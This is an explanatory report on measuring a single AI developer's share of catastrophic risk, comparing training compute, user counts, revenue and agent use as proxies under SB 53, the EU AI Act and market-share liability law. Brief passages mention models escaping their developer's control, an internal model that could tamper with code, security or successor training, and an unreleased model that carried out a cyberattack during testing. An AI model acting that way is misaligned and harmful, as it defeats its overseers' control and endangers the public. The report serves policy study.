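# Measuring one AI developer's share of catastrophic risk

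## What a developer's share of catastrophic risk means

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They build at the same time and compete for the same customers, so the danger from advanced AI comes from the whole group. *Aggregate catastrophic risk* is the chance, over a stated period, that AI from any developer causes a catastrophe. A developer's *risk share* is the fraction of that chance attributable to it.

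If R is the aggregate risk and rᵢ is the part that belongs to developer i, the share is rᵢ / R. The hard part is determining rᵢ, which nobody can measure directly. People who want a figure therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for risk, such as the number of users or the *training compute* (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model). Different proxies can give the same company very different shares.

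### Which catastrophes count

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to cover the most serious harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A footnote distinguishes this meaning from statutory definitions, including California's.

That definition comes from SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, and it is much more specific. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

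- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

These two definitions cover different events. A model that ran a cyberattack on its own and destroyed $2 billion of property would count under California's definition, though the attack would fall far short of destabilising global systems. A slow loss of human control over institutions, spread across thousands of small decisions, could well qualify under Anthropic's definition, yet it might include no single incident large enough for California's.

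Two details of SB 53 affect how a developer's share is counted. The statute exempts information that the public can already get in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore use this exemption if a textbook contains the same recipe, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The statute also uses the phrase "materially contribute", and more than one company can materially contribute to the same event. If an attacker plans with one firm's model and writes code with another's, both firms' statutory risks may include the whole event, and adding them up counts it twice. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this wording with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Fewer companies would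 meet that standard for any given disaster.

A developer's share of catastrophic risk means little until someone states the kind of harm and the period. Older industries routinely state a period. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, and a British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year for the death of a member of the public. The period affects the total risk, since a 1 per cent chance per year compounds to about 9.6 per cent over ten years if it stays constant. It also affects each company's share, because companies' risks do not grow at the same rate. A firm that plans to publish a powerful model in 18 months may account for almost none of this year's risk but much of the decade's.

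The last thing to state is which developers the total includes. If a company accounts for 3 points of a 10-point total, its share is 30 per cent. Leaving out an overseas rival that accounts for 4 points raises that share to 50 per cent, although the company's conduct is the same.

### Risk, causation and blame

A developer's risk share is a forecast of how much of the chance of a future disaster is due to that developer. It can differ from how much the developer contributed to a disaster that has already happened, and from how much the developer is at fault.

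If a developer carries 60 per cent of a year's risk and a catastrophe then happens entirely through a rival's model, the developer has no causal responsibility for it. The 60 per cent may still have been right, just as someone who holds six of the ten tickets in a lottery loses four draws in ten on average. SB 53 has separate terms for the two ideas. "Catastrophic risk" refers to harm that may happen, while "critical safety incident" includes the harm that results when such a risk materialises. Developers have to report those incidents after they discover them.

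Blame depends on whether conduct meets a standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By that standard, a developer that took every reasonable precaution might deserve no blame and still carry a large share of the risk because its models are so capable. A careless start-up with a weak model could deserve blame but carry only a small share.

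Legal liability is a further complication because lawmakers can place it where it is useful. As Kierans and colleagues describe, nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' own security was inadequate, and the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry pays for an accident without limiting the accident itself. Heim and Koessler make a similar distinction for AI in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They defend using compute to decide in advance which models need scrutiny, but say that tort and criminal law after the event should not depend on it.

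### Who needs the number

Legislators need at least a rough measure of a developer's share of catastrophic risk. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a threshold determines only whether a developer is covered, but legislators who set one are betting that the companies above it carry most of the risk. California's legislature included a finding that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the design choices open to the state.

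A regulator that wanted to limit the industry's total risk would need a finer measure, because it would have to divide the limit among companies. No government does this for AI. The closest proposal is Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Mehta argues that reviewing one model at a time misses risk that builds up across several labs, because a trick that defeats one lab's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any lab can react. The proposal covers the systems that labs run internally, and it includes a tier of "Systemically Important" AI institutions whose safety requirements scale with their overall footprint.

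To score a single model, Mehta multiplies its effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach, each relative to the highest level in the sector. A very capable model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum on reach for models above a capability threshold. This minimum is sensible, and it also shows how much any such score depends on judgement.

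*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats catastrophic risk from frontier AI agents as nearly uninsurable in conventional private markets, because the losses would be so large and correlated. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, meaning that one party alone is liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap. If developers instead paid into a common pool, they would need a rule for how much each pays, and risk share is the obvious candidate.

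Companies also use the idea, usually without a figure. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce its models' *absolute risk*, the risk they pose without any discount for what others do, to acceptable levels regardless of rivals. The third version of the policy, which first took effect in February 2026, allows an argument from *marginal risk*, the difference in risk between the world with a model or developer and some stated *baseline*. Anthropic may argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", an argument that depends heavily on which risks count as unavoidable. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, which must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors.

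### Five tests for a measure

A measure of risk share that could serve all these users would have to pass five tests.

1. The shares add up to the whole. If they come to 140 per cent, a common pool charges for risk that does not exist. If they come to 60 per cent, nobody answers for the rest.
2. The measure tracks causes. A company's share should rise when its acts raise the chance of catastrophe. Heim and Koessler set out how loosely compute does this: compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and each link is imperfect.
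3. Outsiders can observe it. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology, in its yearly review of who the law covers, to aim for definitions that a company can apply to itself before training starts, that are simple, and that other parties can verify.
4. It is hard to game. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that companies may exploit thresholds or definitions to reduce their regulatory burden. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might lower a benchmark score without much change in what the model can do, whereas cutting training compute has a real cost in capability.
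5. It rewards safer conduct. A company that makes its models safer should see its share fall. Raw compute and raw user numbers fail here, since better safeguards need not change either.

Metrics that do better on the second test tend to do worse on the third. Koessler and colleagues describe compute as easy to measure but furthest from risk, capabilities as closer to risk but harder to evaluate, and direct estimates of likelihood and severity as ideal, though the methods are still immature. How crude a metric can be depends on its use. Heim and Koessler would tie crude metrics to light, provisional requirements such as reporting, and reserve more burdensome requirements for metrics that track risk more closely. By that logic, a compute figure may be good enough for deciding which developers must report but a poor basis for setting insurance premiums.

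### Three fictional developers

An example with three developers makes the differences between measures easier to see. Developer A leads the *capability frontier*, the highest level of ability that any existing model has shown. B is a little behind and has by far the most users. Both keep their models' *weights*, the trained parameters, on their own servers. C is smaller and releases its model's weights some months after A and B launch their models. Anyone can then download and run C's model.

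| Developer | Position | Weights | Training compute | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leads the frontier | Closed | 50 units | 20% |
| B | Most users | Closed | 40 units | 70% |
| C | Releases some months later | Open | 10 units | 10% |

Developer A's share of the risk is 50 per cent if risk is divided by compute, but 20 per cent if it is divided by users. B's share rises from 40 to 70 per cent with the same change. C's share is 10 per cent under both measures, and neither takes into account that C is the only one of the three that cannot withdraw its model.

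Suppose someone did know the risks. Over one year, A has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, B 0.3 per cent and C 0.2 per cent, each through its own separate accident. In this additive case, the total is 1 per cent and the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Addition is exact if at most one of the accidents can happen, and very nearly exact if they are independent and this unlikely (1 − 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.998 comes to 0.997 per cent). *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring risk within a single AI system, likewise expresses the total risk budget as the sum of separate budgets for datasets, hardware and models.

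Even here, a company's share can change when its own risk has not, so a falling share is good news only when the company's absolute risk has fallen too. If A halves its risk to 0.25 per cent, its share falls to 33 per cent, as the fifth test requires, but B's share rises from 30 to 40 per cent although B has changed nothing. If B doubles its risk instead, A's share falls to 38 per cent although total risk has risen.

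Developers' catastrophic risks often can't simply be added together, because they overlap. An attacker whom A turns away may get the same help from B or from C's downloaded weights, so removing A could barely reduce the total risk. The risks can also depend on one another. For example, if C trains its model on the outputs of A's model, part of the danger can exist only because both companies do. Dividing one developer's risk by the total doesn't work in these cases. Alternatives include leave-one-out shares, which measure the risk that would vanish if one developer were absent, and Shapley values, which average the risk each developer adds over every order in which the developers could have arrived.

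## Sharing out risk by training compute

The simplest rule is to divide the risk in proportion to training compute, without adjusting for these overlaps. This gives A 50 per cent, B 40 per cent and C 10 per cent. The shares always add up to the whole risk, and anyone who knows the compute figures can check them.

### The case for compute

Training compute is a plausible measure of danger because it largely determines what a model can do. *Scaling laws*, regular relationships that researchers have found in past training runs, link compute to a model's prediction error. Heim and Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so more is at stake if it fails. If so, compute reflects some of a developer's reach as well as its technical ability.

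Compute is also easy to count. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would keep roughly 53,000 of these chips busy for a week, and more in practice, because real runs fall short of the rated speed. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data.

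A large training run is also hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast compute with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share. Large-scale training needs thousands of physical chips and a great deal of electricity. A small number of companies dominate key steps in making the chips, so a government can track who buys them and block a sale.

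### Why a threshold is not a share

Existing law uses compute to decide which models or developers need attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can also try to show that the model poses no such risk. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and adds the revenue test for its heaviest duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat compute as a sign of risk even where no statute sets a threshold.

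These are entry thresholds. A developer whose largest model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a rival whose largest took 10²⁷ both cross the European line and take on the same duties, although the rival used 50 times as much compute. A developer just below the line has none of these duties, but its risk isn't zero. Crossing a fixed line also becomes less unusual over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

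A threshold needs much weaker evidence than a share does. A legislator can defend a threshold by showing that models above it are generally more dangerous than models below it, but defending a share requires knowing how fast risk rises with compute. The 50–40–10 split holds only if doubling the compute doubles the risk. If risk rose with the square of compute, the same three developers would have about 60, 38 and 2 per cent. If it rose with the square root, they would have about 43, 38 and 19 per cent. C's share is eight times larger in the second case than in the first, while B's hardly changes.

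Scaling laws don't show which of these is right, because they describe only prediction error. As Heim and Koessler acknowledge, capabilities can jump while error falls gradually, and the harm a capability leads to depends on things outside the model, such as the number of attackers and how well society can defend itself.

### Which compute to count

Even a developer that published everything would have to choose among several figures:

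- its largest final run, meaning the run that produced a released model;
- all its final runs in a year;
- all its training to date;
- its experiments, including trial runs, tests of new methods and models that it never released;
- *inference*, the compute it spends running finished models, for customers or for its own staff.

The little evidence available suggests that final runs account for a small share of the spending on these. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million of the R&D spending went on the final runs of released models, which is roughly 7 per cent of total compute spending. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The totals presumably exclude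 what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with estimates of what the companies' final runs cost. Final runs came to 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 per cent of the company's training total comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. All three percentages measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of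 spending.

The balance between R&D and inference also varies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between the two in 2025, whereas R&D took the larger share in 2024. Anthropic seems to have moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44 per cent a year earlier. The site estimates that at least 66 per cent went on training, research and internal use.

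The choice of compute figure can change a developer's share considerably. Suppose the units in the three-developer example measure compute used in final runs, which make up 10 per cent of R&D compute at A and B but 20 per cent at C, which can copy some of what the leaders have learned. Total R&D compute is then 500 units for A, 400 for B and 50 for C, and C's share falls from 10 to about 5 per cent.

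The compute used in a released model's final training run is the best guide to what the model can do. It doesn't account for a powerful unreleased system that a developer runs in-house, or for whether a model answers a thousand questions a day or a billion. Counting all of a developer's training to date often adds little. If its training compute grows fourfold every year, which Heim and Koessler give as the rate for the field since 2010, the latest year accounts for three quarters of the total. Most of the rest went into older models that may no longer be in service, though a developer can't retire models whose weights it has released.

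A developer's share also depends on which compute the total includes. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a frontier developer's share of all AI compute would be well below its share of frontier training compute.

### When less compute buys more capability

Developers keep finding model designs and training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this improvement in *algorithmic efficiency* the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. *Effective compute* is an attempt to correct for it. It is the training compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the better designs and methods.

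If C's later methods are three times as efficient as those of A and B, its 10 units count as 30. The total rises to 120 effective units, and the shares become about 42, 33 and 25 per cent. C's share more than doubles, although it has no more chips than before. The smallest developer could plausibly have the most efficient methods. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute pushes developers to take risks on techniques that save it, though richer developers can run more of the experiments that show which techniques work.

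The result depends heavily on the multiplier:

| C's efficiency relative to A and B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 times | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| 3 times | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 times | 36% | 29% | 36% |
| 10 times | 26% | 21% | 53% |

Published estimates don't narrow this range much. Heim and Koessler cite work in which improvements made after the main training run helped as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that newer methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, cut the initial training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. Epoch AI calls this a rough figure that rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. These estimates compare new methods with old ones, and such gains would change a developer's share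 only while it had methods that its rivals lacked. If A and B adopted C's methods, the shares would return to 50, 40 and 10 per cent, and all three developers would have three times the effective compute they started with.

Effective compute may track danger better than raw compute does, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now. It is harder to calculate and verify than raw compute, because researchers haven't agreed which measure of performance to tie it to and an outsider might need a company's trade secrets to check it.

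In the clearest real case, GPT-5 likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in *pre-training*, the long initial run on a huge body of text, as in all later training. Developers then found ways to make much heavier use of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million afterwards. For GPT-5, OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model, probably because competition left it no time to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale.

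If risk share followed the largest new training run, OpenAI's share would have fallen, other things equal, when it launched GPT-5, a better model than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's figure went up if all R&D compute is counted. Its spending on that compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI expected the dip in compute for final training runs to be temporary, because reinforcement learning was growing too fast to remain a small part of the cost for long.

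The case also shows that one of the older arguments for compute is out of date. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argued that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI observed that by September 2025 the models with the most training compute were no longer necessarily the best.

Many recent models also do better when they use more compute to answer a question, so a model below a training threshold might match one above it if its user pays for enough of this inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make training thresholds unworkable, though it adds that a model as capable as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute. A threshold that included inference would have to depend on how each customer used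 the model.

### Hooker's critique and the defenders' reply

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so any fixed threshold will soon be outdated. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another figure, and that laws define how to count operations so loosely that companies can exploit the gaps. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her case to policymakers.

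She points to small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5 per cent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This is good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence against judging it by compute, because a small model trained on a lot of data can still use a lot of compute. Her stronger point is that better data and training methods have reduced the compute needed for a given result. She proposes a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, and an index that combines several measures in place of compute alone.

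Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker mistakes what the thresholds are for. They want compute only as an initial filter, followed by capability tests that decide which safety measures a developer must take. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a related argument that if a rule only requires registration, a badly placed threshold just means some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. It adds that rules restricting how a company may deploy a model need careful analysis of costs and benefits.

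The filter argument supports using thresholds but gives little support for using shares. If a developer's share set its insurance premium, no later test would correct an error in that share.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover companies based on features of the company rather than of its models. Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on R&D for broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration, and they say a legislature could count compute spending alone.

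They argue in part that training compute is getting harder to define. Developers use one model to write training data for another, and it isn't obvious which model's total that compute belongs to. Runs fail and restart from a saved copy, and it isn't clear whether to count the repeated work. A developer might even use a model above the threshold to help find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a powerful successor below the threshold. A legislature could settle each of these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have reason to argue for whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

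Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any one model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules that apply to the whole company can cover these failures. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise a threshold based on company spending less often than one based on compute.

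A company could try to stay under the trigger by splitting its R&D among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot among so few firms, and banking law already has tests for companies under common control. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, whose spending would never reach $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer to how the law should deal with those developers.

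The $1 billion trigger is still a threshold, but annual R&D spending could also be a basis for shares, which would favour followers. If each unit of compute costs the same and other R&D costs are proportional to compute, C's share is about 5 per cent by R&D spending, compared with 10 per cent by final runs and 25 per cent by effective compute when its methods are three times as efficient. Denain and Wu explain that a follower might spend so little because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's figures fit that account but Z.ai's don't, so the evidence is limited. If C did save money this way, measuring by spending would lower its share of the risk even if its finished model were just as dangerous.

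## Sharing out risk by users and market share

Training compute does not reflect how many people use a model. The main alternative is to divide risk by *reach*, or how widely people use a developer's systems. In the three-developer example, if risk is divided by number of users, B's share is 70 per cent, A's is 20 and C's is 10.

### Why exposure matters

User numbers work best for measuring the risk of accidents. If 100 million people use AI, and each has the same one-in-10-billion chance per year of accidentally setting off a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1 per cent a year. B's 70 million users account for 0.7 percentage points of that, A's 20 million for 0.2 and C's 10 million for 0.1. Chances this small can be added together, so each developer's share of the risk equals its share of the users.

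Dependence on one developer can increase the risk. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that many *agents*, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, run on the same underlying models. A fault in a popular model therefore spreads to every agent built on it, and one bad update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. User share might understate this danger. If a fault is catastrophic only when it hits more than half of all users at once, B is the only developer that can cause a catastrophe, so its share of the risk is 100 per cent.

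Wide use of a model can also gradually change a whole society. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) describe how a slight political bias in a chatbot could shift public opinion when millions of people talk to it. The model doesn't need to be at the frontier for this to happen. They think harms of this kind are almost certainly occurring already, but say that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

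That is a large concession if the question is catastrophic risk. However, the study leaves out models used in critical settings such as infrastructure and finance, where the failures Stein describes would do the most damage. B's 70 million users probably matter less for catastrophic risk than what B's models control.

### Where the law counts reach

The EU AI Act says in its recitals that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach. Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold poses such a risk. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure.

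Röttger and colleagues propose a way to count each model's users. Companies that serve many users through an app or API would report how many people sent each model more than a set number of requests in a given month. Companies with few users would be exempt. A regulator would add up the reports for each model. The researchers expect a model's reach to matter for systemic risk only when it has millions of users. They reject surveys because people often don't know which version of a model they are using.

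California's SB 53 uses revenue to identify companies that can afford the law's heaviest duties, which is a sensible aim but a different one from measuring risk. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an amendment added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among changes that answered the bill's opponents. The test also counts the gross revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company that earns its money from advertising could exceed the threshold with hardly any AI customers.

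Neither law sets a developer's share of risk by its reach. A tax on each unit sold comes closer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests the US vaccine injury fund, which draws on a tax on every dose, as one possible model for AI harms whose cause is uncertain. About 60 per cent of the fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar tax on AI use would charge each developer according to its reach, and nobody would have to prove which model caused the harm.

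### A drug with 200 makers

The best-known legal precedent for dividing harm by market share is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Sindell developed a tumour and blamed the drug, but too many years had passed for her to find out which of about 200 DES manufacturers had made her mother's pills.

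The court voted four to three to let her sue without identifying the maker. If she brought in companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after her birth. The court counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriage, because that was the use at issue. By the same logic, an estimate of a developer's share of the risk from AI agents should count only people who run agents, not those who just ask a chatbot for recipes.

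In dissent, Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. This is a reasonable objection to damages, but it has little force against a risk share, which is a forecast. New York's highest court went further in 1989. According to LexPlug's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, the court based each company's liability on its contribution to the total risk to the public. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy couldn't avoid liability by proving that it hadn't made a particular plaintiff's pills.

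Market share was a fair measure in these cases because every company made DES to the same formula, so one company's pill was as dangerous as another's. Courts call such products *fungible*, or interchangeable. In *Beyond Market Share Liability*, Rostron (2004) explains that the word can mean that products serve the same purpose, look the same, or carry the same risk. He argues that only equal risk is essential to dividing liability by market share.

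AI models often meet the first condition, since many people could switch chatbots and barely notice. They may meet the second, because a paragraph of text doesn't show which model wrote it. They don't meet the third, because models differ in what they can do, how well they refuse dangerous requests and which tools they can use.

A similar problem arose with guns in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. A jury had awarded about $4 million to a man and his mother after a friend shot him. Nobody ever found the gun. The trial court divided the damages among three manufacturers by their shares of the national handgun market (0.23, 6.03 and 6.80 per cent). Together they owed about $522,000, and no one was liable for the rest.

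The Court of Appeals rejected this use of market share, reasoning that guns are not "identical, fungible products" (quoted by Hausman in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*). The court also held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care in how they marketed their guns, partly because a gun could pass through several dealers, and perhaps a thief, before it was used in a shooting. An AI developer whose model helps a criminal could make a similar argument.

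Rostron, who had represented clients in some of the gun cases he discusses, thinks courts should adjust market shares for differences in risk. They could use safety tests for vaccines, or expert assessments for asbestos brake pads. For guns, they could divide untraced injuries among manufacturers in the same proportions as the injuries investigators have traced. For AI, test results and expert judgement are available, but no one has a record of past catastrophes. Analysts would have to use smaller incidents instead, and the models that cause many of those might not be the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe.

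The same adjustment explains the gap between B's two shares. If A carries 50 per cent of the risk by compute with 20 per cent of the users, and B carries 40 per cent with 70 per cent of the users, the average user of A's models poses about 4.4 times as much risk as the average user of B's. Anyone who divides the risk by compute rather than users is in effect accepting that ratio. If safety tests showed instead that A's users posed three times as much risk as B's, and C's users twice as much as B's, the shares would be 40 per cent for A, 47 for B and 13 for C. B would then pay $470 million into a common insurance pool of $1 billion, compared with $700 million by users alone and $400 million by compute.

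### Four ways to measure reach

A developer's reach can be measured by its number of users, its revenue, the number of *tokens* (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or the number of people who run agents with *action tools*, which can change things outside the model, for example by editing files or sending money.

Suppose A sells mainly to businesses that use its models for long programming tasks, while B runs a popular, cheap chatbot. C has fewer customers, but many of them build agents.

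| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20% (20 million) | 70% (70 million) | 10% (10 million) |
| Revenue | 40% ($100 per user) | 56% ($40 per user) | 4% ($20 per user) |
| Tokens | 50% (50,000 per user per day) | 35% (10,000 per user per day) | 15% (30,000 per user per day) |
| Users running agents with action tools | 50% (3 million) | 23% (1.4 million) | 27% (1.6 million) |

B comes first by users and revenue, second by tokens and last by agents.

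Revenue is the easiest of the four to check, because companies already keep accounts. But it is a poor guide for a developer like C, since other companies can run C's model and keep what they earn from it. Token counts measure how much work a model does, but not what kind. Summarising a long novel, for example, takes far more tokens than deleting a database.

Counting agents gets closer to how a model could cause serious harm. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. Action tools grew from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. But downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, or whose model the agent ran on, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support the same standard for connecting tools. To work out each developer's share, a regulator would need the developers' own records.

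User numbers are also easy to manipulate. If B closed the accounts of 35 million people who only chat, its share of users would fall from 70 to 54 per cent. But it would keep all 1.4 million users who run agents, so the catastrophic risk it poses might hardly change.

### Who the user count leaves out

One malicious user can add more risk than a million ordinary ones. Dividing risk by user share would still work if attackers were spread across developers in the same way as other users, but attackers can choose their model. Suppose ten people in the world are willing and able to attempt a catastrophic attack with AI. Seven might choose developer A because its model is the most capable, two might choose C because they can run its model without being monitored, and one might choose B. B's share of this risk would then be 10 per cent, however many ordinary users it had.

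A model that only its developer's staff can use has no market share. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time. Staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. It had no customers or sales, so it would have added nothing to Anthropic's share of risk under a measure based on either.

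Internal models can still be dangerous. They may work inside the company's systems, where a model that escaped its controls could tamper with code, security or the training of its successors. An unreleased Anthropic model has carried out a cyberattack during testing. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it also requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must send the state summaries of their assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Annex XIII's two user criteria would miss an internal model, because it has no registered users outside the company.

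Counting staff as users would hardly help. If A had 5,000 employees using an unreleased model, they would make up 0.005 per cent of the 100 million users in the example. Tokens would be a better measure of internal use, since a few thousand researchers can run a very large number of agents, but A would have to disclose how many tokens its staff use.

Open weights cause a different gap, because one download of C's model might sit unused on a laptop or serve thousands of employees. Röttger and colleagues therefore reject download counts as a measure of use. Under their reporting scheme, companies that host C's model for large numbers of people would report their users, which would cover much of the gap. The scheme leaves out people who run a model privately for themselves, on the grounds that there are too few of them to affect a threshold in the millions. Leaving them out is reasonable for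 political bias, which needs a large audience, but for catastrophic risk it could miss attackers who chose C to avoid being watched.

### Weighting users by access and autonomy

Defenders of reach can reply that these objections apply only to a simple count of users. A better measure would give more weight to users whose models have more access to outside systems and can do more without asking permission. The European Commission already says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as a systemic risk under Annex XIII. Stein offers a way to grade tools by how consequential decisions are in the occupations they support, so a tool for trading on financial markets would count for more than one for testing software.

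In the example, suppose a person who only chats has a weight of 1 and a person who runs an agent with action tools has a larger weight. B's share falls from 70 per cent to 54 per cent if that larger weight is 10, to 40 per cent if it is 31, and to 35 per cent if it is 50. The 40 per cent figure equals B's share of compute. Nobody knows which weight is right, but stating the weights lets readers see where they disagree, whereas a plain user count implicitly assumes that a student with a chatbot and a bank with a trading agent pose the same risk.

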